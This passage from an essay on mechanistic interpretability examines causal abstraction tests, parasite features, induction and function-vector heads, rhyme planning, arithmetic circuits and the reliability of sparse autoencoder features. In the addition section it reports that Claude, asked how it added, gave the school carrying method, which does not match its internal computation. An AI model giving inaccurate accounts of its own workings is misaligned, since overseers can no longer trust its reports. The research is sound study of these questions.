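Adding one unit to network 2 shows that linear maps are not safe either. Network 3 has the hidden values (a, b + c, b), and its output is still the sum of the first two. The third unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so it never affects the output, and network 3 computes its output in the same way as network 2.

A researcher can describe the hidden layer with three new coordinates: the first value plus the third, which equals S; the second minus the third, which equals c; and the third itself. These are (3, 3, 2) for the base and (9, 9, 5) for the source. Swapping S gives (9, 3, 2). The original hidden values are then (7, 5, 2), and the output is 7 + 5 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. The prediction holds for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. Yet network 3 never adds a to b. The map does the addition, by reading b from the idle unit and changing the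 unit for a so that the two sum to the new S.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such a result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They show that linear maps can produce parasite features under fairly ordinary conditions. Rotations, which cannot stretch or skew the axes, can also produce them under stricter conditions, though they would fail to do so on network 3.

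In one experiment, researchers deliberately tested the absurd hypothesis that a language model uses the gender of a sentence's subject to decide whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" goes with "is" and "the woman" with "are". They trained a map on the model to find a feature that played this role. The model did not write this way, but swapping the feature they found still changed the verb.

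Their other main case is carrying in addition, which researchers had taken seriously as something a model might do. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does this too, replacing its "carry" value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights that gets over 99% of these sums right. A search using a slightly more flexible linear map found a two-dimensional plane in which the swap worked.

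The plane had the structure of a parasite feature. One diagonal separated the sums that need a carry from those that don't, while moving along the other, at right angles to it, changed the answer by ten. The two directions were not at right angles for a feature that the model plausibly does use, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model did not use the plane to add, but it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly.

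A high IIA is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be in the network. The removal experiment is a useful second check because it tests whether the network depends on the proposed part when nothing is being swapped.

### What else an explanation needs

Philosophers debated this problem around 1990, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only means that a system's states can be matched with the computation's states, almost anything implements almost every computation. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also affect one another as the computation's parts do. Geiger and colleagues see the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies even to definitions that require the causal relations to match.

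They accept the result but deny that it is much of a problem. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some permitted change of variables. If every change is permitted, every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task, but a true claim that a network implements an algorithm may explain very little.

They illustrate this with a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes the answer from all four objects in a single step. It also records whether the first two match, but doesn't use this record. After a change of variables, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Many people would deny that the circuit really works that way. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, and that the circuit still meets the minimal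 definition of implementation.

They argue that the minimal definition gives us about all we could ask for if we only want to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But we usually want to predict how a system will handle new cases or further training, having seen only a small sample of what it does. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to manage with shapes and arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the system can feed new inputs into it. That is unlikely if the variables correspond to contrived combinations of activations that play no role in how the system normally works.

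Some evidence supports this. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and others, who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on new versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers should also be able to do this in Turkish lira. Sutter and colleagues found something similar when they tested maps on sentences about gifts, using names that had not appeared in training. On the untrained model, even complex maps failed. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well.

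Testing generalisation thus exposes the worst cases, in which the map has memorised answers. It is less clear whether this can distinguish between two algorithms for the same task. In the experiment with known algorithms, the non-linear maps scored near-perfectly on new inputs, even for the algorithm that the network had not been trained to use. Those inputs were of the same kind as the training inputs, and a more demanding change might have distinguished the two algorithms. The reply also makes the answer depend partly on what we want to predict, so the test does not simply reveal what is in the network.

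### What a pass or a failure means for the dispute

A failed test counts against a particular explanation, but how strongly depends on what the researchers tried. For network 2 the failure is conclusive, because no further detail could turn "add a and b, then add c" into a true description of how that network gets its answer. The explanation is therefore not a sketch of the network's mechanism. For a large network, a failure shows only that the variable was not in the places or the form that the researchers tested.

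Piccinini and Craver can welcome such failures, because causal abstraction lets researchers test what a sketch implies about components. They would say that the failed explanation of network 2 describes another possible system, such as network 1. Weiskopf could reply that the explanation still gives the right sum for any input, but by his own standard an explanatory model should also correctly predict the effects of changes inside the system, and this one does not.

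Passing the test favours the mechanists if the map is simple, the result holds for new kinds of input, and removing the proposed part harms the network's performance. The named variable is then a good candidate for a component, and the experiment has filled in part of the sketch. Weiskopf can accept this, since he never denied that some models turn out to be sketches. If passing depends on an unrestricted map, the result favours neither side, because the rival explanations would have passed too.

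Even a good result on a causal abstraction test establishes less than it may seem to. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an intervention supports the claim that changing one part of a network changes its behaviour under the conditions tested, but does not show that this part is the mechanism for the behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms, each in several places, passed perfectly in one very small network. Craver's criteria for a real part also require more than a successful intervention, including detection by independent methods.

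The test is least useful for fictional components, such as JIM's fast enabling links. Both sides already agree that these would fail, so confirming it experimentally would not change anyone's mind about JIM.

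## Capacities whose mechanism has been partly found

A causal abstraction test requires an algorithm to start from, but researchers often have only a capacity that they have noticed in a network and named. They then trace weights and activations to find out what produces it. If Piccinini and Craver are right, this work should fill in a sketch by gradually replacing filler terms with components. Three well-studied cases, one from an image network and two from language models, seem at first to fit this account.

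### Detecting curves

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. Nobody trained it to detect curves, but ten units in layer 3b seem to detect them. Each responds most to curves in one orientation, and together they cover most orientations.

Before looking for a mechanism, researchers checked that the units detect curves. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing one unit's responses to them. The unit was active in only 11% of cases. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of its activity when weighted by response strength, and the researchers attributed much of the rest to curves too faint to label reliably. Drawn curves could raise the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, whatever their colour or brightness. But the unit also responded weakly to angles, and a barely visible change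 to a curve could shift its activation by several standard deviations.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how earlier layers produce these responses. The earliest units respond to a short edge at one angle. Later units combine edges into lines and small curves, and the units in 3b combine those into larger curves. A unit that responds to an arch, for example, has positive weights from line units that match the arch's angle at each point along it, rising on the left, level at the top and falling on the right. The unit for a sideways arch has roughly the same weights, rotated to match. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter, estimates that this symmetry leaves about a fiftieth as much to understand.

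To check their account, one of the researchers built an artificial version of the circuit, setting its roughly 50,000 weights without looking at the originals. The artificial units' activations approximated the natural ones on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, but the artificial units were less robust to colour and texture.

Building a working copy is a demanding check, because nobody can enter a filler term such as "detects" as a weight. But a working copy shows only that such a mechanism could produce the capacity, which makes it a how-possibly model. The evidence that InceptionV1 actually works this way comes from its own weights. The copy also has trouble with colour and texture, which shows that the original does something the account leaves out.

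The 2021 account had the activities largely right, but its list of components also needed correcting because it treated single units as the only components. The ten units leave gaps at orientations that none of them prefers. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the same layers with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Some of these features responded to curves in the gaps. Gorton also examined a puzzling unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton increased the pressure to use few features at once.

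*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes the same progression from lines to curves in a network with a very different design. This fits Buckner's idea of a generic mechanism that many systems share. None of this work explains how later layers use the curves to label a photograph.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with a country alone, the model will often supply the right city. Its weights have not changed since training, so whatever it learned about the task came from the prompt. Researchers call this capacity in-context learning.

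The first widely accepted explanation involved attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and collects information from them in proportion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B to explain how two heads in different layers can work out that C should come next:

1. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now holds the information that B came just before.
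2. The head in the later layer, called an induction head, starts from the second B and gives most of its weight to the position holding that information, which is the position of C.
3. The induction head copies C from there and raises its score as the next token.

This works even if A, B and C never occurred together in the training data, because it depends only on the repetition.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in both large and small models. In small models made only of attention layers, the heads appeared during training just as the models became better at using context, and removing them made the models worse at it. Larger models were too complicated to analyse in the same way, so the researchers defined induction heads in those models by their behaviour on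 repeated sequences. In a large model, then, "induction head" identifies a component by its capacity, without establishing that the component works by the three steps above.

A rival explanation came from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, who found heads whose output seems to stand for the task itself. To find such a head, researchers average its output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that the examples teach nothing, and insert the average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

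score = P(right answer, average inserted) − P(right answer, nothing inserted)

Some of the high-scoring heads did not behave like induction heads on random repeated sequences.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a new question. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by replacing their output with its average across tasks. Removing induction heads seemed to do considerable harm, but some of the removed heads may have been doing both jobs, because heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights did about as little harm as removing heads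 at random. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still made the models much less accurate.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" attributes its disagreement with Olsson and colleagues mainly to a difference in what was measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affects this measure more than removing function-vector heads does, although the difference shrinks in larger models. People had been using "in-context learning" both for predicting text better as more of it accumulates and for picking up a task from examples, and the two capacities turned out to depend on different heads.

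Whether the sketch was completed or replaced therefore depends on the capacity. The induction account has been replaced as an explanation of how larger models pick up a task from examples. It implies that removing induction heads should ruin the models' answers, but removing them doesn't, and adding detail about the three steps would not change that.

Later work has supported and extended the same account as an explanation of copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on made-up sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five induction heads accounted for 60.8% of one model's ability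 to copy a repeated passage. A larger group that included them accounted for nearly all of it, even though the other members had almost no effect when removed one at a time. The explanation has kept its original components and gained new ones, as one would expect of a mechanism sketch.

The two kinds of head also seem to matter at different places in a text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that, in its models with 3 billion weights, removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. The harm from removing induction heads grew with distance into the text, while the harm from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off.

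Yin and Steinhardt's observations of training suggest that the older account may still partly explain learning from examples. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually changed, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. If so, induction heads help explain how a large model acquires the capacity, though not how the finished model exercises it. The conjecture does not account for function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads.

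The newer explanation is itself a sketch. In the claim that a head's output "encodes the task", "encodes" is one of Craver's examples of a filler term. The experiments identify the heads and show that inserting their output can restore the right answer, but they do not show how later layers get from "capital of" and "Peru" to "Lima".

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". People who say that the model plans mean that it settles on "rabbit" before starting the line and writes towards it. It could instead settle on a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. The finished line could be the same either way, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the model's internal computations in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

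The researchers used attribution graphs, which they build from a substitute for the model. Many of Haiku's units respond to several unrelated things. The substitute replaces these units with 30 million features, few of which are active at once, and the researchers train the features to reproduce the units' effects. The match is imperfect, so for each prompt they add error terms, which make up the difference but have no interpretation. They also copy the attention weights from Haiku and hold them fixed. This lets them calculate how much each active feature directly adds to each later one. The graph's nodes are features and its arrows are these effects. The researchers delete whatever contributes little and manually group features with related meanings.

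In the graph for the carrot poem, features for words that rhyme with "it" led to features for "rabbit" and "habit". These were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, and they raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of that line.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" from another poem. These changes affected the last word only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for instance, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night". The earlier words changed to suit the new ending, although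 it no longer rhymed. In the carrot poem, suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line to words that would lead to "habit".

For this poem, "plans" is now much more than a filler term, because an early state represents the ending, brings it about, and influences the words in between. The 70% figure measures how often a plan takes effect when researchers insert one, not how often Haiku makes one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the substitute lacked the right features or because Haiku does not always plan. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, on poems and other subjects. Because the graphs hold the attention weights fixed, they do not explain why attention heads carry the information about "rabbit" from the line break to the end of the line.

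Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, made the claim precise enough to test on other models. They say a model plans a word if an internal state causes it to produce both that word later (forward planning) and earlier words that fit it (backward planning). In their simplest test, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "a" or "an" before it gets to "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the models worse at this. When a model failed, multiplying those features by five often corrected it, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

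The result was different for couplets. The larger Qwen-3 models found a rhyme for more than half of 985 first lines, and often had features for a rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning. Maar and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the plan?* that they could alter both forward and backward planning in 23 open models by steering with average differences between activations. The findings may be compatible, because a model can respond to an inserted plan without making one itself. Hanna and Ameisen saw something similar in prose, where steering Qwen-3 models towards chosen words produced both kinds of planning.

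*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the claim that planning happens at the line break. Jacopin tested four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights. In one of them, adding a feature for a rhyme word at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme at the end. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the inserted word and keeps the poem's original rhyme.

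Jacopin had searched for features differently from the Anthropic researchers and might have missed the ones that carry a plan. So in the one model that rhymed well enough, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The next line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme word, but the model used little or none of it to choose the next rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines places where a researcher can read off the coming rhyme separately from places where changing the activations changes it.

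Jacopin treats the result as a limit on how far the finding extends, not a refutation, because Haiku is far larger than these models. If that is right, two models can both write rhyming couplets while only one of them plans. This favours Piccinini and Craver over anyone who would judge the explanation by behaviour alone. It also means that in the smaller models, a plan at the line break probably doesn't correspond to any component that further research could find.

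### Whether chosen cases support the general thesis

Piccinini and Craver's premise is about functional analyses in general, but researchers did not pick these cases at random. *Curve Detectors* says curves were a good choice because they are a modest step beyond edges, are easy to draw, and appear a few layers from the input. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and say that the limits of their tools undoubtedly biased the selection. As Bantegnie argued about psychology, success in some cases supports a conclusion about only some analyses.

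Failures are also hard to interpret. An attribution graph may give no insight because the components exist in a form that the substitute model cannot capture, because the researchers had the wrong explanation in mind, or because no short description exists. A readable graph can also contradict the explanation people expected, as happened with addition. Because a mechanist can blame the tools for almost any failure to find an explanation, the three quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying insight are weak evidence against the thesis.

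A fairer test would start with a list of explanations chosen before anyone looked inside the network, and count how many led researchers to components. Hanna and Ameisen came closer to this than the other researchers by running three grammatical tasks on a family of models. They had good results with "a" and "an" and with "is" and "are", but weaker ones with the Spanish articles "el" and "la". All three tasks involve choosing a word to agree with a later one, so they are a narrow sample.

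It also matters which part of a capacity researchers have explained. Saying that the chair network "abstracts from pose and lighting" ascribes to it an ability to ignore differences. The curve units in InceptionV1 have a small version of this ability, because they respond to a curve whatever its colour, brightness or texture. The hand-built circuit reproduced their selectivity for particular curves much better than their invariance to colour and texture, so even in this unusually well-understood case, researchers have explained how the network detects a shape more fully than how it ignores everything else.

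## Named features and algorithms that fail to match parts of the network

Researchers who have traced how language models add have mostly found something other than the column-by-column method children learn. If a model used that method to add 36 and 59, some component of the model should hold the carried one.

### How language models add

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two groups of features working in parallel. One group estimates the sum's approximate size, and the other computes its last digit from the last digits of the two numbers. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

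When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Claude's account is therefore no better as evidence of how it got the answer than a guess by someone who has never examined the network.

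In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used patching to find which parts of four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, affected their answers to arithmetic problems. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where units in the later layers raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 units in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of the units there, were enough to get most of the problems right.

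Most of these units follow a rule of thumb. In 226 − 68, for instance, one unit is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Other units respond to whether a number is even, or to the range that one of the numbers falls in. Many rules each raise the score of 158 a little, which gives it the highest total, though no single rule picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted the rules into types and wrote a program that matched 91% of the important units to at least one type.

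They then set all the units of one type to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 units per layer whose rules applied to a given sum reduced accuracy almost to zero. The list of types is the weakest part of this evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, they drew it up by looking for patterns that people would recognise.

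Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating the helix, rather like turning the hands of a clock. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a similar method in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses the same 28 units in one layer for ordinary sums, months and days of the week. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February.

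The 28 units fall into groups, and each group adds remainders. For 8 + 6, the remainders after division by 5 are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. The remainders after division by 10 are 8 and 6, which add up to 14, leaving a remainder of 4. These results fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same research, the model also places each number on a larger circle of 100, which is less precise but can tell 14 from 4 and 24. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination of an exact last digit and a rough size in Haiku. To change the model's answer by steering, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, which is why Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

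The two accounts of Llama may describe many of the same units. A unit that is active whenever the answer ends in 4 is a rule of thumb on one account and part of an adder for remainders on the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular features but think these features are only part of the mechanism. The same units handle numbers and months, which favours a reusable adder over a loose collection of rules, at least for that layer.

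Other evidence seems closer to the school method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and reports that sums with a carry use the same mechanisms as sums without one. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) probed Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that information about carrying becomes readable partway through the layers. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), activations for the same answer digit split into separate bands depending on the carry from the column to the right.

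But the model may not use the information that a probe can read. A rough estimate of the sum is enough to infer the carry. If 36 + 59 is in the nineties, the units must have produced a carry, because the tens add up to only 80. The search for a carry variable in Llama 3.1, described earlier, found only a parasite feature.

Some small networks trained only to add three-digit numbers do learn to carry. Different parts of these networks add the digits, check whether each sum reaches ten, and add the carried one in the right place. "It carries the one" is therefore a good description of those networks but a false one of Haiku, even when both give the same answers.

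### How a sparse autoencoder finds and labels features

The evidence about Haiku relies on features that the researchers extracted with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. If such features are not parts of the network, then "estimates the size of the sum" may not describe a part either. Researchers usually expect them to be parts because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to recover these directions.

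Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text (500 million tokens in this case) and record the activations of one layer. For each token this gives a vector x of 2,304 numbers.
2. Compute a much longer list of numbers from x, z = f(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Here the list had 73,728 entries, one for each feature.
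3. Rebuild the original vector as a sum of directions, x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c, where d₁ is the direction of the first feature, z₁ is how active that feature is, and c is a constant vector.
4. Adjust the weights, constants and directions to reduce the loss, and repeat.

In the standard version, the loss is

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises activity, so most features are zero for any given token. λ sets the balance between the two. Instead of penalising activity, some designs keep only a fixed number of the largest entries in z.

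Labeling tens of thousands of features by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models. Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 passages that most strongly activated a feature and asked a model to describe what they had in common. A second copy of the model then received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and had to identify which ones did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of passages the second copy classified correctly, so guessing would give about 0.5. The label depends only on which texts activate the feature, not on how the feature affects the output of the network being studied.

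### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers were demonstrating what happens when an analysis doesn't correct for the number of places it tests. If it tests 10,000 places, and each has a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, about 500 will pass.

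Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave the language model BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for signs of whether each review was positive or negative. Several activation patterns correlated significantly with the answer, and a simple probe predicted it better than chance.

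The comparison with the salmon is a little unfair, because a dead brain receives no information about photographs, whereas the random network receives the words. Random weights turn "dreadful" and "delightful" into different vectors, so a probe may be able to tell them apart, but this would not show that the network has learned to judge reviews.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the trained weights with random ones of similar magnitude. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the features of the random models got interpretability scores close to those of the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random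 vector.

Features of a random network can have clear labels because text is already full of regularities. A given word appears rarely, and random layers largely preserve the difference between it and other words. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract. The interpretability score does not capture this difference between random and trained networks. The result therefore undermines the score as evidence that a feature is a learned part of the network, but it doesn't show that no features are learned parts.

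As a remedy, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose running every analysis on a copy of the network with random weights as well, and counting only what the trained network adds. When they tried this on probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank. They regard it as a very low bar, since an explanation can pass this test and still be wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues made the autoencoder partly random without changing the network. In one version, training could move each feature's direction no more than about 37 degrees from a random starting point. The resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. In a test of editing facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained autoencoder. The test replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in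 Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

An allowance of 37 degrees lets training change the directions considerably. With the directions fixed completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and in another design the share of variation the autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Training evidently has some effect, but the usual scores are poor measures of what that effect is.

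The same researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions. Each vector had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions. Some directions were much more common than others, as in real text. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reconstructed about 71% of the variation. When every direction was equally common, the fourth design recovered nearly all of them, while one of the others recovered three. An autoencoder can therefore describe a layer's activations fairly well using the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than an argument against using them.

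### Features that change with the starting weights

If a sparse autoencoder found the real parts of a network, training it twice should produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features reappeared. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not an inventory of what the model uses.

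Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across autoencoders carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The others matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. But they are not just noise, because different autoencoders often find the same small region of activation space and divide it differently. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field using axes that point in different directions, and neither pair of axes would be part of the field.

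This partly answers Paulo and Belrose's worry. Researchers who want to know whether a feature is a component can at least check whether it reappears after retraining. If it doesn't, they can treat the surrounding region as the candidate component.

### Labels that fail on inspection

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined ready-made autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Some features matched their labels. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

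A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Reducing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. A feature supposedly about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after "cup of", even when the cup contained poison, but did not respond to the word "coffee" by itself.

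Ronge and colleagues think that the "coff" feature undermines the claim that autoencoders find features resembling human concepts. It shows that a label can be wrong. But the direction itself does fairly well on the tests for a part of the network, because it responds consistently to a string of letters and changing it affects words that contain that string. A better label would fix this explanation without changing the list of features.

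Other cases are harder to fix by relabelling. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture, and found that the features did not reliably respond most to the terms chosen for them. Another feature, labelled as being about climate change, was active on over 96% of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that very frequently active features can reflect real computation, such as tracking a token's position in the text. If so, the climate change feature may be a part of the network even though its label is badly wrong.

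These examples are hand-picked, so they do not show how often labels fail. Ronge and colleagues reply that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on labels for safety.

### Many explanations of one small network

In a network with only a few units, researchers can check every candidate explanation. Méloux and colleagues did this for a network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

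They first looked for circuits by deleting everything outside a given subset of units and connections and checking whether that subset still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as simple logical operations, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or over 45,000 in total.

Suppose a unit outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. A researcher who counts anything above 0.25 as "on" will say the unit computes OR, while one who sets the threshold at 0.75 will say it computes AND. Changing the threshold is enough to make rival explanations fit here, whereas the theorem about unrestricted maps relied on very contrived maps.

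Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where it could fit. One algorithm for XOR, for example, checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and accepts either case. They tested two algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

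As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

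Some of these explanations are compatible. Two circuits can each be enough to produce a result, as either kidney can be enough to keep a person alive, and a mechanist can count both as parts. Different interpretations of a single unit are harder to reconcile. A mechanist could say that the unit in the example counts how many inputs are 1, and that "AND" and "OR" are both coarse descriptions of it, but this gives up the logical algorithm that the researcher was looking for. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity could not single out one explanation.

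### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the work on sparse autoencoders makes sense only if features are what a network computes with. The strongest form of this view is that everything a network represents corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand. A long enough list of features would then describe the network completely. Few researchers explicitly defend this "strong feature hypothesis", but plans to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one seem to depend on it. Some autoencoder researchers reject it but accept the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

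One objection is that an autoencoder can find tidy features that are not the primitives of the computation, meaning the variables that the network's own steps use. Suppose a layer has two units. One outputs 1 for blue things and −1 for red things, the other outputs 1 for eggs and −1 for cubes, and the next layer reads them separately. An autoencoder with room for four directions of length 1 could learn "blue", "red", "egg" and "cube", or it could learn "blue egg", "blue cube", "red egg" and "red cube". Both lists rebuild every activation perfectly. A blue egg has the vector (1, 1), and its activity costs are

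- separate properties: 1 + 1 = 2
- whole objects: √2 ≈ 1.41

The loss is therefore lower for the list of whole objects, although the network uses colour and shape. With enough directions, an autoencoder could even give every example its own feature.

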